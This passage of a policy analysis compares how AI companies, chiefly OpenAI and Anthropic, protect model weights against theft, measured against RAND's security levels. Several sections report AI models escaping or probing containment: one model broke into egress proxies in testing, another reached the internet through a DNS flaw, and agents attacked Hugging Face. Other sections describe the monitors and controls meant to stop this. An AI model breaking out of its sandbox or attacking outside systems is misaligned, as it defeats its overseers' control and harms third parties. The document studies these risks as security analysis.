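| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

If a theft needs two willing people, the rule greatly reduces the risk from a small group but helps far less with a very large one. The last column overstates the danger, because two thieves would still have to find each other and be able to approve each other's requests. However, a thief who can deceive an honest approver needs no accomplice, so the middle column applies in that case.

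The companies also reveal little about who approves requests. OpenAI mentions "authorized personnel with appropriate oversight", and Anthropic mentions "employee approval". This matters because a teammate who wants the project to succeed is a weaker check than a member of the security team who doesn't depend on it. RAND is more specific about copying the full weights, which it says should require several approvers, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

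Requiring an executive's signature helps prevent theft by junior staff, but not by the executive. To guard against senior people, RAND wants the security team at SL4 to have the authority to refuse to compromise on security, whatever others in the company want. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say whether their approval rules bind the chief executive, or whether a senior engineer could switch them off. Changes to Anthropic's RSP need the board's approval and a public record, and staff can report violations anonymously. Those rules would make it hard to weaken the policy in secret, but they don't govern who can alter the settings of an access system.

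The final gap in the companies' disclosures concerns how they protect and review access logs. Both say they record or monitor access, but logs can help stop an insider only if someone reads them in time and is free to act on them. If the engineers who administer the system can also edit its logs, the most capable insiders can hide what they did. RAND requires uneditable logs at SL2 and hardware protection for them at SL4. Without helping a thief much, OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose whether they do the same, and whether the people who read the logs report to someone other than the people they monitor.

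### A trusted engineer asks for a copy

Suppose an engineer with a good record intends to steal a model. The engineer has a real need to move the model to a new cluster of machines, and asks a colleague to approve a copy.

At RAND's SL2, the engineer may not need the colleague. Staff can copy weights to another server that meets the same security rules, and the system only records the copying. At SL3, the colleague's approval isn't enough. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve the copy, which must stay within the access control system and count towards a number of copies fixed in advance. The approvers may well agree, since the reason is real, but the engineer would then face the restricted interfaces that protect every copy, including the new one. RAND's defence at SL3 therefore doesn't depend on anyone noticing the engineer's intentions.

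Under Anthropic's rules, the engineer would have to use a login device, give a reason for the request and get the colleague's approval. The colleague can check that the new cluster exists, but not what the engineer plans to do later. Whether the theft then succeeds depends on whether this kind of work allows direct access to the file, and whether the limits on outgoing data slow the transfer enough for someone to notice. A successful theft would be a serious breach, but it wouldn't mean Anthropic had missed its ASL-3 goal, because that goal excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone who can make this request counts as one.

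At OpenAI, the engineer would request a role through AccessManager, and more than one person would have to approve it. The permission would expire, but any copy made before then would remain. OpenAI's published texts don't mention a separate approval for copying, so it is unclear whether permission to open the storage includes permission to copy its contents. The list of approved internet destinations would block the simplest ways to move a copy out of the research environment. Monitoring might catch other attempts, but the engineer's colleagues would already be expecting a large transfer to a new cluster.

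## When stronger security becomes due

A company can describe its controls in detail without saying when it must have them. A security promise also needs a trigger, the event that makes stronger protection due. RAND's scale classifies systems by the attackers they could stop, but it has no trigger and doesn't specify which models need which level, or by when.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their security requirements to what a model can do, which is sensible because protection is expensive and a thief gains little from a weak model. It is harder to decide when the requirements should take effect. Filters against misuse matter once customers can use a model, so a company can finish them shortly before release. But the weights are worth stealing much earlier. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished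 product. If stronger security becomes due only at release, a thief can attack the weaker defences throughout the testing period.

### Claude Opus 4 and an unconfirmed threshold

The main threshold for ASL-3 concerned a model's ability to help people make weapons. Anthropic had to apply the standard to any model that reached this threshold and to any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below it, including when test results were inconclusive.

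Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but it warned that later models might. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 anyway, after ruling out the need for anything stricter, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

This is a good way to design a trigger, since capability tests take time and can miss things. Being able to reverse the decision also makes it easier to be cautious. However, the Opus 4 decision is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure, because the company chose to act early, partly to refine the protections before it needed them. A harder case would be a model that clearly crossed the threshold before the security was finished. Version 2.2 of the RSP required a pause in that situation,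 but Anthropic has since dropped that commitment.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse before a High model is deployed externally, but it requires "appropriate security controls as they [the models] are developed". The practices in Appendix C.3 therefore seem to be due during development, which is the right time to guard against theft.

OpenAI requires a full set of capability tests before deployment, so a model could spend months in training before anyone determines whether it is High. The company partly addresses this by promising to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. It can also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts justify it. In both cases, OpenAI decides when the concern is serious enough to act.

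A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. But C.3 covers only High models, and in April 2025 OpenAI had not written an equivalent for Critical ones. It committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

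AI Lab Watch said in 2025 that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high", which may be why the missing standard did not seem urgent. OpenAI had less than 16 months to write the standard.

The framework's first version, from December 2023, was more explicit about theft. OpenAI promised security suited to preventing "model exfiltration", the removal of a model from its control, for any model that scored high or critical before mitigations. The pre-mitigation score is the right one to use because a thief may be able to remove the mitigations. The 2025 version keeps part of this idea by testing models with almost all their safety refusals removed.

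OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under a clause in the new version that Fortune (2025) highlighted. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The case for lowering weight security is strongest if the rival has published its weights, because a thief would then gain little by stealing OpenAI's. It is weaker if the rival only sells access with poor filters, because a stolen copy of OpenAI's model would be harder to withdraw than that access. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

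### Twenty-seven days in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted before it was sure, announcing stricter security controls and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

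OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra could exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results were open to some interpretation, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

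Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first public warning and the release. A company can change permissions, rewrite network rules and encrypt more files in that time, but it can't build a physically separate data centre. Most of what OpenAI added must therefore have been fairly quick to install or already under way. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about seven months before it confirmed Astra as Critical, but RAND thought that even most of its urgent priorities would take about a year. Test results therefore come too late to trigger the slowest security work, which a company has to start on the basis of forecasts.

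### Whether OpenAI halted

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the August slowdown in Astra's development, which would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

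The framework calls for a halt, which is stricter than what OpenAI did. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But it continued smaller-scale training, and some work on Astra went on under the new controls. The two-week pause is hard to attribute to the Critical threshold alone, because OpenAI was also hardening its systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

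Whether this complied with the framework depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began only once OpenAI was sure, it began on 1 September, after the largest run had restarted. If a serious possibility was enough, it began in early August, when some development continued. The framework requires additional safeguards for a model "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it doesn't clearly require a halt.

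It also matters whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. The company said it restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Those requirements may amount to such a standard, and the framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI may have kept to the wording of its commitment, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the requirements.

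### Keeping thieves out and keeping the model in

OpenAI announced its new security measures in several posts between 7 August and 3 September. Some protect the weights from people who want to steal them. Others stop a model from taking actions that OpenAI has not authorised, such as attacking another company. The table sorts the measures by what each would probably do.

| Measure | Announced | Keeps thieves out | Keeps the model in |
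|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight protection and encryption, including for checkpoints | 7 August and 3 September | Yes, its main use | Somewhat, if a model tried to copy its own weights |
| Stronger access controls for checkpoints | 3 September | Yes, its main use | Somewhat |
| Fewer standing privileges and shared services | 18 August | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation from the internet and other networks | 7 and 18 August | Yes, by blocking ways out | Yes, its main use |
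| Better security logs and detection | 7 and 18 August | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted tools and stronger sandboxes | 7 and 18 August | A little | Yes, its main use |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | 7 and 18 August | Only if the thief uses a monitored model | Yes |
| Alignment tests before internal use, then a limited rollout | 3 September | No | Yes |

Only the top two measures in the table mainly address theft, and OpenAI described each in a few words. OpenAI had already said in May 2026 that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit, so readers can't tell what the stronger encryption added. It might, for example, have begun encrypting checkpoints earlier in training.

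OpenAI gave much more detail about monitoring its models. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has published no comparable estimate for its new weight protections.

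The emphasis matches the risks OpenAI described. Both *Path to Astra* and the system card focus on two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use the model, or the model could act without authorisation. OpenAI did not list theft of the weights as a separate route, although a thief would avoid most of its defences against malicious users.

The system card gives a rough idea of how much those defences restrict the model. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit under the ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. A thief who removed the refusals might get close to the higher figure, with no one checking the purpose. OpenAI may count theft as one way for a malicious person to obtain the model, and it says the system card leaves out details that could help attackers.

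### Barriers under test

In a test described in the system card, OpenAI gave its models 22 pieces of software to break into, inspired by the kinds it uses internally. They included three egress proxies, which are programs that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke into ten, including one of the proxies, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into only one, which wasn't a proxy. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because containers, operating systems and virtual machines add further layers. The result shows why an approved list of destinations needs other defences behind it, though it doesn't show that anyone could get OpenAI's weights out. A thief with a model like Astra would also be a more capable attacker.

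In August OpenAI said that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not reach the internet by itself. But on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI statement. The model exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A thief might have been able to use the same flaw to smuggle data out in DNS requests, although probably too slowly to copy a whole model.

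OpenAI's next major control also concerned the behaviour of its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system announced in November that can block a research job's further requests for output from a model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all such requests. This is a strong way to stop a misbehaving agent, but it wouldn't stop a person from copying a weights file, because copying it requires no model output.

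### No published Critical standard

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework or a security standard for Critical models. The update it expected to make before any model reached Critical therefore seems late. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework when it confirmed Astra's rating.

OpenAI may be developing parts of a replacement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices". By November, according to Raj, it required an approved safety case for every research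 job in which a model acted as an agent. A safety case could cover theft as well as the model's behaviour, but OpenAI would have to specify which attackers the argument must address.

OpenAI has released a second Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that a small group of vetted customers would get a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Vetting customers limits who can use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI, but it doesn't protect the weights.

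## Whether OpenAI has placed itself on an external scale

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on its own scale. Readers would need an external scale to judge how well OpenAI guards Astra's weights, because a company that defines its own levels can also decide what counts as reaching them.

### What would count

A company places itself on an external scale when it makes a falsifiable claim that a specific asset meets a level others defined, such as "Our weight storage meets SL3". In the *Countries* paper, OpenAI promised that its international partnerships would meet "the highest standards of security and compliance". That promise doesn't qualify because it doesn't name a scale, so nobody could show that OpenAI had fallen short.

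Amazon has used an external scale to describe one component of its security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Amazon as saying that it keeps the encryption keys for its stored model data in a service certified at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2. This is a US government standard with four levels for equipment that protects such keys. The claim applies to a specific asset and uses a level that Amazon didn't define, and a buyer can look up the certificate. The certification doesn't measure how hard it is to steal Amazon's weights by other routes.

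A company can use a familiar label for its security level without placing itself on an external scale. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wrote its own numbered security levels. Its level 2 is supposed to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups and organised crime, while RAND's SL2 is meant to protect only against professional opportunists.

### The standards OpenAI cites

OpenAI refers to several outside standards in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and in Appendix C.3 of the Preparedness Framework. Its wording varies from one standard to another.

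| Standard | What it covers | OpenAI's strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | How a company manages information security | Certified (2026) |
| ISO 27017 | Additional security guidance for cloud services | Aligned (2026) |
| ISO 27018 | Personal data in public clouds | Aligned (2026) |
| ISO 27701 | How a company manages privacy | Aligned (2026) |
| SOC 2 Type II | An auditor's report on a company's controls over a period | Audited (2026) |
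| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of controls for US federal systems | Aligned (2025) |
| FedRAMP | Approval of cloud services for US federal agencies | Aligned (2025) |

To obtain ISO 27001 certification, a company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to deal with them. It has to justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard's annex. An outside firm then checks that the company runs this process properly. A company that plans for careless staff and one that plans for foreign spies could both deserve their certificates. OpenAI doesn't state in the framework which systems its certificate covers.

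For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and controls, and an auditor from an accounting firm assesses them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months, for example by checking that someone approved each access request in a sample. This is useful evidence that staff follow the rules. But if the company's rule requires one approver, the auditor will check for one, even where RAND would want several. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

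NIST SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls. A companion document sorts them into low, moderate and high baselines, which FedRAMP also uses. A company could place itself on this external scale, but the right baseline depends on how much harm a breach would do, not on who might attack. OpenAI doesn't name a baseline in C.3. FedRAMP approval applies to a particular cloud service, so approval for a version of ChatGPT would not necessarily cover the machines on which OpenAI trains its models.

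None of the standards in the table specifies which attackers a certified or approved system would stop. They were written for organisations of every kind, from hospitals to payroll firms, which face different attackers. By contrast, NIST's SP 800-172 adds requirements meant to counter "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. OpenAI does not cite SP 800-172 in C.3 or the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

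### Certified, audited and aligned

"Certified" is the strongest of OpenAI's three words because an outside body either issued a certificate or didn't. "Audited" is nearly as strong, although an audit can end with a list of exceptions. "Aligned" has no threshold, so a company that follows most of a standard can use the word, and perhaps so can one that started from the standard but left out the expensive requirements.

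In 2025 OpenAI wrote only that its practices "align with" ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP. A year later it listed ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the ways it validates its controls, which is a real improvement on the 2025 wording. It still described its security programme as "aligned with" three other ISO standards, two of which cover personal data. The newer text doesn't mention NIST SP 800-53 or FedRAMP.

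OpenAI also considered standards written specifically for AI. In C.3 it called them "nascent" and said they might provide useful frameworks, giving as examples the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative and NIST's AI additions to its guidance on secure software development. It did not mention RAND's scale, which was then 11 months old. In 2026 it added that its approach to safety risks drew on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, neither of which ranks attackers.

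### Europe's security goal

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to requiring OpenAI to say which attackers it plans for. In Commitment 6, which METR quotes, signatories promise enough cybersecurity to keep the risks from model theft and unauthorised access acceptable. The first measure under that commitment requires them to set a "security goal" that specifies the threat actors their security is meant to protect against, including insiders and non-state outside attackers, and takes account of what their models can do.

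The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, was stricter and would have committed signatories to at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, with higher levels to follow. The final text of July 2025 dropped the reference to RAND and let each company set its own goal. The attackers that companies must still consider are close to those in RAND's definition of SL3, which are crime syndicates and insiders. But the final Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded those attackers are, so a company could meet this requirement with a much less demanding goal than SL3.

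OpenAI evidently had the Code in mind when it wrote the security chapter of the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The four rows of OpenAI's table match four of the five headings in the Code's security appendix almost word for word: protection of unreleased weights, hardened interface access to them, insider threats and security assurance. OpenAI covers the fifth, general security measures, in a paragraph about network, device and personnel risks.

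This correspondence helps clarify the ambiguous phrase "unreleased model weights". Under the Code, a company has to protect a model's weights until it either lets anyone download them or securely deletes them, so it must still protect the weights of a model it only sells access to through a chatbot. If OpenAI took the phrase from the Code, its claims about encryption and approval should cover the models behind ChatGPT.

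The correspondence does not extend to the security goal, because OpenAI's public text states a goal but not the kind that the Code asks for. OpenAI introduced its table as a list of measures "to meet the goals described above". The preceding paragraphs describe those goals as protecting critical assets, including weights, training data and customer data, from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". They do not specify which attackers OpenAI wants to protect these assets from, and the table adds only insiders.

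OpenAI may still have complied with the Code. It describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of a fuller safety and security framework, and the Code lets companies remove details from public summaries if publishing them would weaken security. The fuller document may specify which attackers OpenAI aims to protect against, in which case European regulators would know this even though the public doesn't.

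The framework also doesn't connect OpenAI's three tiers of dangerous capabilities to security, a gap that the Code's wording makes easier to notice. The highest tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical threshold. OpenAI explains what makes a model Tier 3, but not whether a Tier 3 model gets stronger weight protection than a Tier 1 model.

### California's requirement

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for their frontier models. According to the text METR quotes, the framework must describe how the company approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

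The law sets no minimum level of security. It also doesn't require a company to state how capable an external party it expects to stop, so a description that doesn't distinguish an amateur from an intelligence service could comply. OpenAI's four rows address most of what the law mentions but contain little about tampering.

The law's main force comes from requiring a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework and barring it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A specific promise therefore binds a developer legally far more than a vague one does. If a company wrote "we maintain SL3," the state's attorney general could check that claim. The law makes companies publish something about weight security, but it also gives them a reason to keep it general.

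### RAND's levels in OpenAI's documents

OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level in Appendix C.3, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, or in three other documents from 2026 where a level would have fitted naturally.

In its April 2026 policy paper *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI wrote that preventing unauthorised access to a model, its weights and "the operational knowledge surrounding it" was among the most important safety controls for models with strong cyber capabilities. It also said it was "continuing to raise the security baseline" in its research and production environments. This compares OpenAI's security with its own past, so a reader who doesn't know the starting point can't tell what level of security the company has reached.

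The April paper also says that OpenAI works with "leading organizations to independently stress test" its security, which could have produced a result on an external scale. The only partner it names is Microsoft, with which OpenAI had recently expanded its cooperation on defence. Microsoft has the expertise, but it is also a major investor in OpenAI and runs the cloud that hosts OpenAI's research environment, so it would partly be testing its own work.

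The other two documents are the August and September posts about Astra. In August OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier work. Those recommendations might show what OpenAI considers adequate, but the post doesn't include them. In September OpenAI reported Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The post gives no comparable figure for the defences around Astra's weights.

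This null result covers only those five texts. An OpenAI employee might have mentioned a level elsewhere, such as in testimony, a job notice or an interview. Such a remark would be evidence of what OpenAI's security staff are aiming for, but it would count as the company placing itself on RAND's scale only if the employee stated, with the company's authority, which level OpenAI had reached and for which systems.

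### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale without claiming to have reached any particular level on it. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and recommends a security level for each, "in line with the RAND framework". METR collected these recommendations.

| Capability threshold | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Helping people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 |
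| Cyberattacks, first level | SL2 |
| Harmful manipulation, first level | SL2 |
| Accelerating AI research | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

DeepMind's recommendation of SL3 doesn't establish that its models have that level of security. The framework also allows a model to go ahead below the recommended level if DeepMind otherwise judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capability. If all the leading companies had weak security, each could cite the others under a clause like this. AI Lab Watch also complains that DeepMind gives no details that would make its plans credible and has no way for outsiders to hold it to them.

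Even so, the table shows that DeepMind recommends only SL2 for models that could help people build weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a similar danger, and the attackers ASL-3 covers are closer to those in SL3. Readers can therefore see that DeepMind's target is lower and ask why. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a similar danger, but readers can't tell from C.3 whether OpenAI's target is closer to DeepMind's or to Anthropic's.

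DeepMind treats RAND's security levels as goals and expects the measures needed to reach them to "evolve substantially". This lets it use RAND's definitions without committing to a checklist from 2024.

### Companies that name an attacker

A company can also identify its adversaries in ordinary words. Of the 12 companies whose policies METR compared, 11 address the security of model weights, and six of those 11 indicate which outside attackers they have in mind. The table shows those six and OpenAI.

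| Company | Attackers named | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, among others | In force since May 2025, according to Anthropic |
| xAI | "A motivated non-state actor" | Implemented, according to xAI |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Required for models that it rates high-risk |
| Google DeepMind | Those in RAND's definitions of SL2 to SL4 | Recommended |
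| Magic | Non-state attackers, and eventually states | Promised for when its models become dangerous enough |
| G42 | Criminals, terrorists and state-backed groups | Tied to its own capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | Required for High models |

Meta, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA also leave the class of outside attacker open in the passages that METR quotes, so OpenAI's silence isn't unusual.

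xAI's wording is the boldest in the table. It says its standards are "sufficient to prevent" theft by the kind of attacker it names, without qualifiers such as "most" or "likely". METR's excerpt contains no evidence for this claim, but a theft by a criminal gang would disprove it.

### The case for silence

The best security argument for saying nothing is that attackers can use a stated limit to choose their targets. If OpenAI wrote that it could stop criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, every such service would learn that an attempt might succeed.

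A company that discloses the limits of its security tells states very little. RAND had already written in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and Anthropic has said that ASL-3 doesn't cover state operations that target the company. An intelligence service that wants OpenAI's weights will also investigate for itself and is unlikely to give up because a policy document is vague. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a company that could stop only amateurs and opportunists, because admitting this might attract criminal gangs that would otherwise have assumed the target was too hard. Although secrecy is therefore most valuable to companies with weak security, OpenAI's silence isn't good evidence of weakness, since a well-defended company might also stay silent on its lawyers' advice.

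A company can also name the attackers it defends against without revealing its security controls. Microsoft's phrase "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" doesn't help a thief find a server or avoid an alarm. OpenAI could write, for example, "We design security for High models to stop organised criminals and our own staff, but not foreign intelligence services that target us."

OpenAI has done the reverse of what the secrecy argument recommends. In June 2024 it published product names and a description of AccessManager, but not the class of attacker it aims to stop, which would probably be less useful to an intruder. OpenAI is also willing to discuss attackers in general. Its April 2026 paper covers criminal groups, state-backed cyber activity and competitors in "adversarial jurisdictions", but mainly as threats to other people's systems or as rivals likely to develop similar models.

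Legal exposure is a better explanation. California can penalise false statements about a framework, and customers or investors might quote in court a security claim that OpenAI failed to meet. This is a good reason to avoid promising that a theft can't happen, but a weaker reason to avoid stating an aim. If OpenAI said that it designed its security to stop organised criminals, a theft by such a group would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI had lied about the design. Stating which attackers are out of scope could reduce the exposure, because nobody could claim that the company had promised to stop them.

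OpenAI could also object that no scale is mature enough to use. It had seen this problem by 2024, when it proposed six measures that included AI-specific audit and compliance programmes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. No one certifies RAND's levels, so a company would have to grade itself. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, because outsiders can't see enough of its systems. A company that honestly claimed SL3 might then earn no more trust than one that lied, and it would have taken on the legal risk without any benefit.

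That is a strong objection to announcing "we are at SL3", at least until someone competent can check the claim. It is a much weaker objection to using the scale to state a target, as DeepMind does, because a target doesn't need to be certified and RAND's definitions of the attackers are more settled than its lists of security measures.

OpenAI has had two good opportunities to adopt a target. It must review the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least every 12 months, and it has said that the review may consider new industry standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the other opportunity, the revision of the Preparedness Framework. The revision will need a security standard for Critical models, and OpenAI could specify in one sentence which attackers that standard is meant to stop.

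## What outside analysts have inferred

OpenAI's main security texts don't place the company on RAND's scale, but several outsiders have tried to. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in 2025 that the themes in OpenAI's High standard sounded to him like "SL2 or slightly better". His estimate applies to the text of Appendix C.3, not to OpenAI's systems.

In an AI Lab Watch post from about August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2. OpenAI had said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks from its models' biological capabilities, without naming the attackers it could stop. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 would be appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The post gives no evidence about OpenAI's systems beyond what the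 company had published, so his guess probably rests on his reading of its documents.

### Estimates of actual security

Other estimates come from people who work on AI security or try to forecast it. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 task force, gave a range for the industry in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) made an estimate for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) is a write-up of a talk Ladish gave as head of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay written after April 2026, argues for better protection of the models that companies use internally.

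| Source | Subject and date | Estimate | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | OpenAI, about August 2025 | Slightly above SL2 | Published texts | A guess |
| Thiergart | Most frontier companies, May 2025 | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4, some much lower | Her own assessment | A personal estimate |
| Dean | OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2024 | Level 2, on a modified scale | An assumption about staff access | High uncertainty |
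| Summary of Ladish's talk | Most AI companies, 2024 | SL2 to SL3 | None given | Not stated |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier companies, 2026 | Broadly SL3 | None given for the level | Stated as fact |

Only AI Lab Watch and Dean name OpenAI. Within Thiergart's range, the company could be among those ahead of the average or those well behind it. Her work with the industry probably gives her better information than the public has, but outsiders can't check it. She also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so a company that allowed it would fall short of that level, however good its other controls were.

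Dean thought insider risk kept OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, because he assumed that around 1,000 employees could interact with weights in their daily research. He doesn't say whether they could open the weight files or only use the models through software that prevents copying, which would be much less risky.

He also changed the scale so that a company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. RAND requires only that the system can "likely" stop the attacker. A company that stopped 80% of attempts by crime syndicates might therefore qualify for RAND's SL3 but not for Dean's level 3. He expected companies to harden their security towards level 3 during 2026, so quoting his level 2 as a description of OpenAI in late 2026 misuses his forecast.

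Such guesses can be partly checked in Google DeepMind's case. Its framework only recommends security levels, but the company has said it implemented SL2, according to AI Lab Watch, which finds the claim entirely credible. In December 2024, Dean thought Google might already be at level 3. Both could be right, because a company that has implemented SL2 may have done more, but outsiders could easily have overestimated Google's security.

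None of the estimates specifies which copies of the weights it covers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies also run internal versions without safety refusals and versions trained to misbehave for research. A company might protect its main model at SL3 but one of these versions only at SL1, and a single level for the whole company would not show that the copy a thief would most want is less protected.

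The estimates mostly fall between SL2 and SL3, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Lab Watch's guess about OpenAI's security adds little to its reading of OpenAI's standard, since the same person made both from much the same documents. People in this small field also hear each other's estimates. Dean based some of his forecasts partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, and Thiergart referred to AI 2027 in her talk a month later. The newsletter essay doesn't explain where its figure came from, so it may be repeating a common view. Dean's and Thiergart's estimates are still probably the closest to independent, because he reasoned from staff numbers and she seems to have relied on contact with companies.

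### Grades for published plans

Ratings of safety frameworks are even further removed from actual security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework and OpenAI a C+. Outside experts chose these grades after reading evidence on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Protecting model weights is only one part of treating risk, and the experts were free to decide how much it counted. The institute says it "cannot assess" companies' investment in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. For OpenAI's safeguards, the institute's grading sheet uses the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, not the more specific *Frontier Governance Framework*.

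SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' frameworks for managing AI risk. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scored companies on 65 criteria, giving 0% for any principle that a framework didn't mention. In a later SaferAI analysis, Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 51%. These percentages measure how complete a company's plan is, not how much of the security it needs is already in place.

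The Future of Life Institute's ratings aren't independent of SaferAI's either. The institute's own panel decided the grades, but the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If both organizations rate a framework poorly, they may be responding to the same omission.

A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), came closer to companies' actual practice. It describes 17 interviews held between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. RAND asked which security controls AI companies found hardest to implement and where the government could help. It did not grade companies, but it concluded that their differing approaches probably lead to uneven security across the industry, which is a good reason not to apply an industry estimate to OpenAI.

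### From a list of controls to SL2

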